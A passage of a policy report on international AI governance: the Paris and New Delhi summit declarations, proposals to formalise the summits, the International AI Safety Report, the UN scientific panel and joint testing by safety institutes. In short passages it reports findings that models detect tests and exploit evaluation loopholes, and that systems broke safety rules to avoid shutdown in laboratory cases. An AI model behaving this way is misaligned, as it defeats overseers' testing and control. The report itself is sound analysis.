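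Companies came to Paris mainly to announce investments and show products. Many of the Seoul signatories had by then published the safety frameworks they had promised, but CSIS observed that none presented its framework at the event. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes sessions on company frameworks and new security threats that participants hastily organised in hotels around the city.

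### Why the United States and Britain stayed out and China signed

The United States declined to give its reasons for not signing, as the Law Gazette noted, so any explanation rests on press reports and American officials' general remarks about AI. RUSI cites a report in *The Times* that Washington had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. CSIS likewise reports objections to the emphasis on multilateral bodies and to the language on inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

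The final wording fits these reports. The statement does not mention existential risk, but the signatories made sustainability a priority and reaffirmed their support for UN initiatives on AI. If *The Times* was right, the United States had one of its three conditions met and refused to sign without the other two.

Vice President JD Vance's speech suggests the same. He told the leaders that he had not come to talk about AI safety and warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He also cautioned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, saying that partnering with such suppliers "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reported. But China's signature cannot have been the whole problem, because the United States had endorsed the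 Bletchley Declaration alongside China and would later do the same with the New Delhi text.

Britain gave an almost opposite reason. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States.

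Opinion in Britain was divided over the government's refusal to sign the Paris declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, struggled to find anything in the text that the government could disagree with. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact warned that Britain was risking its credibility on safe AI. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it left room to work closely with American partners.

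The official explanation is reasonable as a description of the text, which contains little about national security. Days after the summit, Britain also renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute, so the government was putting more weight on security at the time. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention national security or use the word "governance", and this makes the explanation harder to accept. The United States also signed that declaration. A wish to avoid an open split with Washington would explain both British decisions better than the stated reason does, although no public evidence proves it.

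China did not publish a specific reason for signing. The Chinese government (2025) reported that Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who attended as President Xi Jinping's special representative, had spoken in favour of inclusiveness and better global governance. In a joint statement with France in May 2024, China had said it was willing to take part in the summit. Beijing presented Zhang's trip as a way of carrying out that understanding, according to the announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit*.

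The text also suited China. It ties AI governance to the United Nations, where China has a permanent seat on the Security Council, and calls for help for developing countries without imposing any duty on Chinese developers. After Seoul, Brookings had suspected that Beijing avoided arrangements it considered Western-centred, an objection that applied far less to the Paris statement than to the Seoul texts. China was also seeking a place in technical safety work. Shortly before the summit it introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association, which DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets as an attempt to gain "a seat at the table" after other countries had formed a network of institutes without it.

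Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but also did not sign the Paris one. RUSI writes that multiple countries from the Bletchley process refused, but a government may be missing from the list for other reasons, such as slow approval at home.

### The New Delhi declaration

The New Delhi summit, held from 16 to 21 February 2026, was the first of the series in a developing country. It combined a trade fair of more than 300 exhibitors with a meeting of leaders. Fortune (2026) reported that most people expected the declaration on Friday, but it didn't come out until late on Saturday, with the United States and China among its supporters.

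The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven parts, which the hosts called chakras: access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy-efficient systems. Each part follows much the same pattern, in which the signatories recognise that something is important and then "take note" of, or recognise, a related voluntary initiative. These initiatives include a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources and the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone may use and adapt.

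The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in this short text, which never mentions "risk" or "safety". In the part on secure and trusted AI, the signatories observe that it remains important to understand "potential security aspects" better, and they recognise measures led by industry. They use "we will" about themselves only once, when they say they will work to foster a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity, and nobody could establish whether a government had failed to do that.

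The number of signatories rose after the summit, so published figures differ. By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported three days later that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91. The copy on the website of the Indian embassy in Belgrade includes Bangladesh but not the other two, and lists 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Adding Costa Rica and Guatemala gives 89 countries and two organisations. The signatories include Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

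This time the United States, Britain and China all took part. The text meets every condition that Washington had reportedly set for Paris. It leaves out existential risk, the United Nations and the environment, apart from a passage on the energy and natural resources that AI consumes. American officials may have had other motives for signing, including good relations with India. But their refusal to sign in Paris suggests that they might also have rejected a text that included the UN and sustainability.

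AI companies made two voluntary promises at the summit, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), the first concerns evidence about how people use AI in practice. Such evidence would help governments plan for changes in work and education, and the companies currently hold most of it. This promise differs in kind from the Seoul pledge to withhold a model that is too dangerous. A company can share a lot about how customers use its products without revealing anything about what its next model could do if misused.

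The investment pledges were much more definite than what was agreed on governance. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed that the country had secured more than $250 billion in commitments to invest in infrastructure, NewsX reported. The figure comes from the summit's host, and promised investments often fall through or take years to carry out. Even so, it indicates what a host can gain from a summit, and why the next host may want to design its programme around investors.

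### The declarations side by side

Seoul has two rows in the table because leaders and ministers adopted separate texts there.

| Declaration | Signatories | Does it name severe risks? | Promised acts that an outsider can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined in 2024) | Yes, up to "catastrophic" harm | None |
| Seoul Declaration, leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Only risks in general | None |
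| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes, including help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight | Proposals for risk thresholds before the Paris summit, as an ambition. Apparently not met |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | A public-interest AI platform and observatories on energy and work. None on severe risks |
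| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and one UN agency | No | None |

The table appears to support a common suspicion that governments obtained more signatures by agreeing to less. Neither of the two texts with the most signatories names a severe risk. The suspicion is also plausible because every additional government can object to a phrase, and the easiest way to satisfy everyone is to delete the phrases anyone dislikes. CSIS makes this point about Paris, where the number of countries made consensus much harder to reach.

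Group size explains the details less well. The smallest group, the eleven signatories of the Seoul Declaration, produced a vaguer text about danger than the 28 who signed the ministers' statement the next day. The Bletchley signatories, a mixed group of about thirty, still agreed on strong language about risk. Nobody has tested whether ninety signatories could do the same, because neither France nor India made severe risk the subject of its summit.

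Paris is an awkward case for the theory in another way. The French organisers weakened the Bletchley language and left out severe risks, but still failed to win the support of the United States and the United Kingdom, two of the governments that matter most to frontier AI. The United Kingdom complained that the text was too thin on security.

Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit, all except Nigeria and Turkey also endorsed the New Delhi text. Even with new countries in the series, those 26 could have issued a second, stronger statement among themselves, as smaller and larger groups had issued separate statements in Seoul.

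The better explanation for the thin content is that the hosts wanted to talk about something else and the new American administration did not want to talk about safety. More governments then signed, at least partly because the text asked little of them. New Delhi is the one summit where the hosts do seem to have weakened the text to gain support, and they seem to have wanted the United States' signature more than a long list of signatories.

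The early summits do little better in the last column of the table. The Paris and New Delhi summits mainly dropped a shared description of the risks. That description had some value, because a government that has called a risk catastrophic finds it harder to dismiss later, but it never obliged governments to act.

### Was safety abandoned, or access ignored before?

Paris severely disappointed the people who had worked on the Bletchley agenda. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in his RUSI commentary that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than merely giving it a lower priority. They relegated discussion of the new International AI Safety Report to a back room, and delegates heard from the opening address that existential risk was science fiction. He found that present-day harms also received little attention, so it is difficult to argue that France had simply replaced speculative dangers with real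 ones. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign the statement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

These critics stress that leaders were giving less time to severe risks just as the evidence for them was getting stronger. CSIS points out that the capabilities of frontier models, and the risks, had grown enormously since the first summit.

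The hosts describe the same change as a correction. Britain had invited a small group of countries with relatively advanced AI industries, and most of the world's governments had no part in the Bletchley Declaration. The later signatories include Bhutan, Ethiopia, Fiji, Mozambique and Nepal. Few of their citizens are likely to build a frontier model, and many lack the affordable connections and computing power needed to use one. In The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), Vaishnaw said the main achievement of New Delhi was that everyone had accepted that AI services should reach all of society. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had likewise called at Paris for access for all, especially in poorer countries.

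The complaint about who attended Bletchley is fair. An accident or attack involving a powerful model could harm people in countries that had no say in the rules, and governments that get nothing from a process have little reason to support it. The suggestion that nobody else was dealing with development is less fair. RUSI lists the United Nations, the OECD and the G20 among the bodies already working on wider social questions and on sharing the benefits of AI, and presents Bletchley as a complement to them.

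A stronger objection to the hosts' position is that they delivered little to widen access to AI. Access depends on chips, electricity, data and trained people, all of which cost money. The New Delhi declaration contains no fund, no target for connectivity and no promise by any rich country to pay for anything. The infrastructure commitments that Vaishnaw announced were for India. Paris did better with Current AI, although its $400 million is small compared with the sums that investors promised France. People who care mainly about poorer countries therefore have nearly as much reason to be dissatisfied as those who care mainly about catastrophic risk.

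The hosts could have called for cheaper access to AI and named the dangers of the most capable models in the same declaration. The Bletchley declaration covered both benefits and dangers, and began with the benefits. Leaving out severe risks was a separate decision, and wider participation does not explain it.

### A series without a secretariat

No permanent body runs the summits. A government volunteers to host, pays for the meeting, chooses the theme, draws up the invitations and leads the drafting. Switzerland, for example, had arranged the finances and preparations for the 2027 summit before its president announced in New Delhi that it was ready to host. The organisation behind each summit ends with the meeting, and nobody is responsible for checking what became of earlier promises.

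This arrangement let Britain call the first summit quickly, without first negotiating a charter or a budget with other states. It also lets a government put its own effort into a subject it cares about, as Britain did with safety. But the next host can then drop the subject entirely. The Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds, for example, could continue only if France, the next host, was keen to pursue it.

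A week before the Paris summit, the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the improvised series of summits had to become more formal. Its thirty authors include Yoshua Bengio and several Chinese specialists. The paper credits the summits' early achievements to their unusual format, regular schedule and ability to get concrete commitments from governments and industry. Drawing on other international bodies, it makes six recommendations and examines five design elements: hosting, the secretariat, the choice of participants, the agenda and the frequency of meetings.

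Each element could become more formal, but this would have drawbacks, and the first four summits give some idea of what they would be.

| Element | Practice so far | A more formal version | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | One government volunteers and pays | Past, present and next hosts plan together, as in the G20 | The host has less control over an event it is paying for, so fewer may volunteer |
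| Secretariat | None | A small permanent staff, perhaps inside an existing organisation | Governments must fund it and agree where to put it. The UN may be unacceptable to Washington, and a Western club to Beijing |
| Participants | The host decides | A fixed membership, or separate groups for separate subjects | A small group looks exclusive, and a large one agrees on less |
| Agenda | The host decides | Standing items, such as progress on earlier promises | Hosts must give time to failures and to subjects they would prefer to avoid |
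| Frequency | Irregular. The gaps have grown from about six months to sixteen | A fixed yearly date, with expert meetings in between | Officials' time, in a calendar already full of AI conferences |

A standing agenda item would be the cheapest of these reforms, since it requires no new institution and almost no money. It would have obliged somebody in Paris to report on the thresholds. A permanent staff could do more, such as keeping a public record of which governments and companies had kept their promises. Neither reform would have made the United States sign in 2025, because keeping a subject on the agenda does not make a government care about it.

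Some European officials drew the opposite conclusion from Paris. They told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and concentrating instead on existing international bodies and the scientific panel that the United Nations was planning. That would reduce duplication and give every country a voice. But it would also give up a meeting that leaders and the heads of AI companies attend together, and move the discussion to the United Nations, which Washington reportedly did not want mentioned.

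Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed to keep the summits but take safety out of them. He argued that combining extreme risks, economic growth and social inclusion at one meeting would increase friction between the groups that care about each and dilute the final text. He preferred separate channels in which technical and security experts would deal only with the most advanced models. Britain and the United States would start, since they had the strongest testing institutes, and allies would join later. Countries on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, could help bring in China. He expected a narrow agenda to be easier for the Trump administration to accept because it would not require broad regulation.

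The New Delhi summit supports his prediction about diluted texts, but his plan has drawbacks too. Experts can compare tests and agree on methods, but they cannot commit a government to stop a dangerous model, and a specialist channel seldom gets the attention of a president or prime minister. The plan would also do little for the governments that complained of being excluded from Bletchley, since the institutes with the most expertise belong to a few rich countries.

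### Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

The Swiss government has scheduled the next summit for 21 and 22 June 2027. It will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva, immediately before or after AI for Good, an annual conference of the International Telecommunication Union, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. The organisers' two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and progress for everyone, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The second brings back the word "safe", which had disappeared from the New Delhi declaration, though "safe use" could mean anything from accurate medical software to the control of frontier models.

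Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) reported in July 2026 that Swiss officials want to establish "stable and effective processes" for international discussion of AI governance. No earlier host had made continuity a declared priority in this way. The officials did not specify whether they meant a secretariat, a fixed agenda or a better handover between hosts. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for such a process at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance that month. "Multi-stakeholder" means that companies, scientists and civil society have a role as well as governments.

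The government announced some practical details on 12 August. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reports a cost of about 6 million Swiss francs and the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, who led the European particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will be responsible for carrying out the plan. She has experience running the kind of institution the summits lack, a lasting scientific body that many governments finance together. The government will accept sponsorship but says that sponsors may not exert undue influence on the event. This caution is justified, because the companies with the most money to offer are likely to include those whose models the governments will be discussing.

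In September, Rösti told a Swiss industry forum that the summit would succeed despite its rather small budget, as reported in Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Six million francs can pay for a two-day conference but would not support a permanent staff for long, so any lasting process from Geneva will need money from other governments or a place in an organisation that already has funding.

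Switzerland endorsed both the Paris and the New Delhi texts, which may make it an acceptable host to governments that disagreed about the Paris text. It has less influence over what happens after its own summit. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), which covered the Swiss president Guy Parmelin's announcement in New Delhi, reported that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Parmelin said Switzerland looked forward to working with the Emirates. If the two governments agree on a common agenda before June 2027, a promise made in Geneva is more likely to be taken up in 2028 than the Seoul thresholds were at the summit that followed them.

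## Shared scientific reports for governments

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley summit and has continued through every summit since, although each host has set its own agenda. It reviews research on the abilities and risks of the most capable general-purpose AI, and on ways to reduce those risks. Its second full edition came out in February 2026. Five months later, a new United Nations scientific panel released a broader assessment. In both, experts summarise the evidence and leave policy to governments, so the reports are useful only if governments trust them and act on them before they go out of date.

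### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Britain commissioned the report for the governments at Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the exact wording. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country nominates one member, who comments on drafts. If discussion does not lead to agreement, the chair decides, and members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.

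Officials wrote those rules for the first report, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar arrangement in the second edition. More than 30 writers, led by Bengio, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, produce the text. Outside specialists review early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to the government nominees, a group of senior researchers, civil society organisations and companies, and the writers decide which comments to accept. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition, which covers the risks of their own products, but they had no vote on it.

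The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the report's secretariat until the participating countries chose a long-term international host. A year later, people from Britain's AI Security Institute were still running the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The report therefore depends heavily on the British government's support and Bengio's reputation.

### The comparison with climate reports

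The UK government said in 2024 that the report's principles drew on best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). But Britain did not copy the most political part of the IPCC's process, government approval of the summary. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that scientists write the IPCC's assessment, but governments approve its Summary for Policymakers line by line.

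A government that has approved every sentence of a summary cannot easily dispute it later, so negotiators can start from agreed facts. But approval takes time and lets governments soften findings they dislike. Tony Oweke reports in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that IPCC assessments take six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Oweke previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

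Some specialists wanted governments to have a similar power over AI reports. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed giving the UN panel an advisory council that could change the wording of a report if two thirds of its members agreed. The UN did not give its panel such a council.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the wording | Scientists write the assessment. Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and the writers | The 40 members, by "broad consensus" |
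| What governments do | Help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members through the General Assembly |
| Time between reports | Six to seven years | About a year, with shorter updates | A year, with briefs on single topics |

### What changed between editions

Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The field moved so fast that the team added two shorter updates, in October and November 2025. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the summit in New Delhi.

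The most worrying change in the 2026 edition is the finding by Bengio and colleagues that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. This behavior also weakens the evidence behind other findings, because much of what governments know about the newest models comes from such tests.

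The International AI Safety Report records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than a test showing that a model does give such help. The report also found more evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, including by groups associated with states. Much of that evidence comes from security analyses by AI companies, which can see how people use their own models but choose what to publish.

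The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered, and concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN's new panel. The omission is not evidence that those problems have eased.

### Which governments backed the 2026 edition

Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. The countries include Britain, China, France, India, Japan and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States. The US Department of Commerce was listed in the 2025 edition. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to support the final version.

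The reason for the United States' decision is not public. It may have objected to the content, or the decision may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international bodies, since it had left the World Health Organization the month before.

Backing the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* is a modest commitment for a government. Each government nominates an expert to give technical feedback, and the report states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Nominations can come late, and in July 2025 the report still listed Australia as "awaiting nomination".

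The American withdrawal nevertheless shows an advantage of leaving the wording to the chair. Under line-by-line approval, the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, could have contested every sentence about their products. Under Bengio's rules, it could object or withdraw but not block the text. American researchers and companies continued to contribute, and the report came out on time. The drawback is that the government best placed to act on the findings has not endorsed them.

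### How the UN chose its panel

UN member states promised a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on technology policy. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 by resolution 79/325, which also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where the panel would present its work. The Secretary-General drew up a shortlist, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 experts for three years. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel.

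States disagreed about how close the panel should be to governments. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some part in guiding it and more say in nominations. Richer countries firmly opposed giving governments any way to influence it. They largely got their way, but the compromise resolution was vague and did not say how the panel should set its rules of procedure. The members had to devise these themselves while writing their first report.

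There was wide agreement that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Oweke doubts that it can be, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies now coordinates the secretariat, although Oweke says that member states did not want to entrust it to that office, which has policy aims of its own.

### The July assessment and the Geneva dialogue

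The panel held its first meeting in March 2026 and released its report on 1 July. In those months, members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, security and child safety. It omits military uses because the General Assembly excluded them from the panel's mandate.

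The panel's main warning is that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It also noted that developers set their own risk thresholds without outside verification, a weakness throughout the Seoul commitments.

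Much of the report concerns countries that do not build frontier models. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China has 15%, and other countries share the rest. The panel argues that countries that use foreign models also need to be able to test and adapt them. In one example, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

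The members wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the size of this risk is poorly understood. They also listed more than 40 types of governance instrument and found little evidence about which work.

Five days after the release, the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international forum on AI to include all 193 UN member states alongside companies, scientists and civil society. Bengio and Ressa presented the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in plenary, which gave delegates a common account of the evidence, though they had little time to absorb it. The report's web page offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French.

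About 1,500 written submissions arrived before the meeting. Governments ranked help with building national capacity as their first priority, while most other groups put safety first. The same division separated the hosts in Paris and New Delhi from their critics. The United States took part at working level, and its representative spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

Experts at a Brookings meeting later in July gave the Dialogue mixed reviews. Several thought the panel had moved the UN's discussion of AI beyond capacity-building into safety and security, and some saw the Geneva session as the first real opportunity for poorer countries to shape global rules. Others found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue's current mandate allows only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

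### Overlap and independence

Governments now have two scientific reviews of AI, the 2026 safety report and the UN panel's, with the same person in a leading role in both. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who also sit on the UN panel, were senior advisers to the safety report. The panel repeatedly cites that report, including for the "evidence dilemma", the idea that governments must either act before the evidence is clear or risk acting too late.

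The overlap is smaller than these links suggest. The safety report covers frontier risks in depth, while much of the UN panel's report is about languages, jobs, health and education. There is also a political case for having both, since a UN body can reach governments that were not at Bletchley. But on deception by AI models or loss of human control, a government should not treat the two reports as independent confirmation of each other, because the UN panel's report partly repeats the safety report's conclusions.

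Tucker and colleagues question the UN panel's independence more broadly. Its donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but the panel has not published the amounts, the conditions or its members' individual interests. The critics stress that this is not evidence of improper influence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

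They also object that the panel presented a consensus when its mandate was to document scientific disagreement. The complaint is justified. Forty experts in different disciplines must have disagreed about catastrophic risk, and a government cannot tell from the report which claims most of them would defend and which they merely tolerated. The British rules at least allow advisers to dissent in a footnote.

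Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel's claims about capabilities rest heavily on data from developers or people close to them, even though the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own models. Such reliance is hard to avoid when companies control access to the models, but the panel could still have marked which figures came from developers and explained how it had checked them.

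The UN panel's chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. Recommendations are hard to avoid, however. The panel also wrote that a UN-based platform was "one promising option" for regular talks among governments, developers and scientists, which comes close to recommending a larger role for the UN, which created the panel.

### What governments have done with the evidence

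The clearest signs of influence are in how laws classify risks. Participants at the Brookings meeting said that the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, draw on both the International AI Safety Report and a report the state commissioned. They also said that the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. Anonymous remarks in a meeting summary are weak evidence, but if they are right, officials in two rival countries have taken ideas from the same source, and shared terms would make it easier for them to compare incidents. Neither example shows that a government imposed a stricter rule because of a particular finding.

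The summits have been less encouraging. The organisers of the Paris summit gave the first full edition little attention. For the second, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword praising thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety commitments as practical ways to reduce severe failures. Less than three weeks later, his government hosted a summit whose declaration mentions neither "risk" nor "safety". Ignorance cannot explain the omission, because Vaishnaw had seen the evidence and publicly welcomed it, and it shows that informing a government about a danger does not ensure that it will want to discuss it.

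### Evidence that ages within a year

Even a willing government has to deal with findings that quickly become outdated. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend held, the February 2026 figure of half an hour would grow to between about two and seven hours by the time the second Global Dialogue opens in New York in May 2027. The two reports may not measure exactly the same thing, and trends can break, but a delegate who relied on the February figure would probably be badly out of date. The IPCC's six-year timetable would be far too slow, because even at the slower rate the length would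 double about ten times between reports, roughly a thousandfold increase.

Shorter publications can give governments newer evidence. Bengio's team issued its two updates in 2025 for this reason, and the UN panel plans briefs on urgent topics between its annual reports. Oweke notes that the briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny.

A report can also become outdated within weeks. On 1 July the UN panel wrote that there was growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions, and cited laboratory cases in which systems broke safety rules to avoid shutdown. By 23 July, experts at the Brookings meeting were discussing a case outside the laboratory, the breach at Hugging Face.

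## Joint testing by government safety institutes

Bengio's team and the UN panel mostly summarise tests run by others, often the companies that make the models. Government safety institutes can run their own. Since November 2024, ten of them have cooperated in a network that has published three joint testing exercises and a guide to good practice. The institutes have made real progress towards measuring models the same way. But most of the leading models belong to American companies, and in 2026 the US government showed that it could decide which foreigners were allowed to use them.

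### The Network and its change of name

According to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the work of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes builds on the statement of intent on safety science that leaders adopted in Seoul. The United States hosted the Network's founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes.

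In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep up with the technology, but these reasons do not explain why the members removed "safety".

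*Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) treated the renaming as part of a trend. Britain's institute had dropped the word "safety" in February 2025, and by June the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) listed the US government's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence, and described the Network's founding without using the word "safety".

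The most likely explanation is that the members wanted a name the Trump administration could support, though this is an inference from the timing. The new name also fairly describes their work, since they had mostly studied how to test models and had not tried to establish whether any particular model was safe.

### The three exercises

The institutes ran each exercise on a small number of models and published the methods along with the results.

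| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading institutes | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models, one with open weights and one without |
| Subject | Mathematics, reading comprehension and performance across languages | Safeguards against five kinds of harm, and cybersecurity | AI agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information, and cybersecurity |
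| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 |
| Scoring | Software, against known answers | One judge model and human reviewers | Two judge models and human reviewers |

A judge model is a language model that grades another model's answers. Institutes use judge models because people cannot read thousands of answers in ten languages every time a company releases a new model. The later exercises tested, in part, whether judge models are reliable.

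### How a test setting changes a score

The three institutes that led the first exercise wanted to try out working together and did not expect to learn much about the model. They suspected that two of their three tests were already too easy for it. The results were still instructive because the institutes got different scores when they tested the same model on the same questions.

One test, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems written in words. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples first and had it write out its reasoning before answering. As the institutes reported in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, Singapore measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams then exchanged code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to two settings:

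1. The limit on the length of an answer. A model that reaches the limit while it is still reasoning never gives its answer.
2. The way the software picks the final answer out of the text. If it looks in the wrong place, it marks a correct answer as wrong.

Once the teams had aligned these settings, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%. The measured error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the errors first counted there came from the institute's test setup.

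In a second test, the institutes deliberately used different methods. The test, SQuAD2.0, measures reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether a model invents an answer. The American team had the model reason step by step, spent extra time refining the instructions, and reported a score of 82.7%. Singapore and Britain gave only basic instructions and reported 77.5% and 73.3% respectively. All three scores are valid, but the American one is closer to what the model can do with skilled help, while the other two are closer to what it does for someone who simply asks.

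A government that relies on such scores needs to know which kind it has. If a rule had required at least 75% on this test, the same model would have passed in two countries and failed in the third. The consequences are more serious when the test measures a dangerous ability. If an institute makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities, it may conclude that the model is below a risk threshold when more persistent testing would show that the model had crossed it.

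The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the American team had provided worked examples only in English. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests, and they followed this advice in the second exercise.

### Safeguards in ten languages

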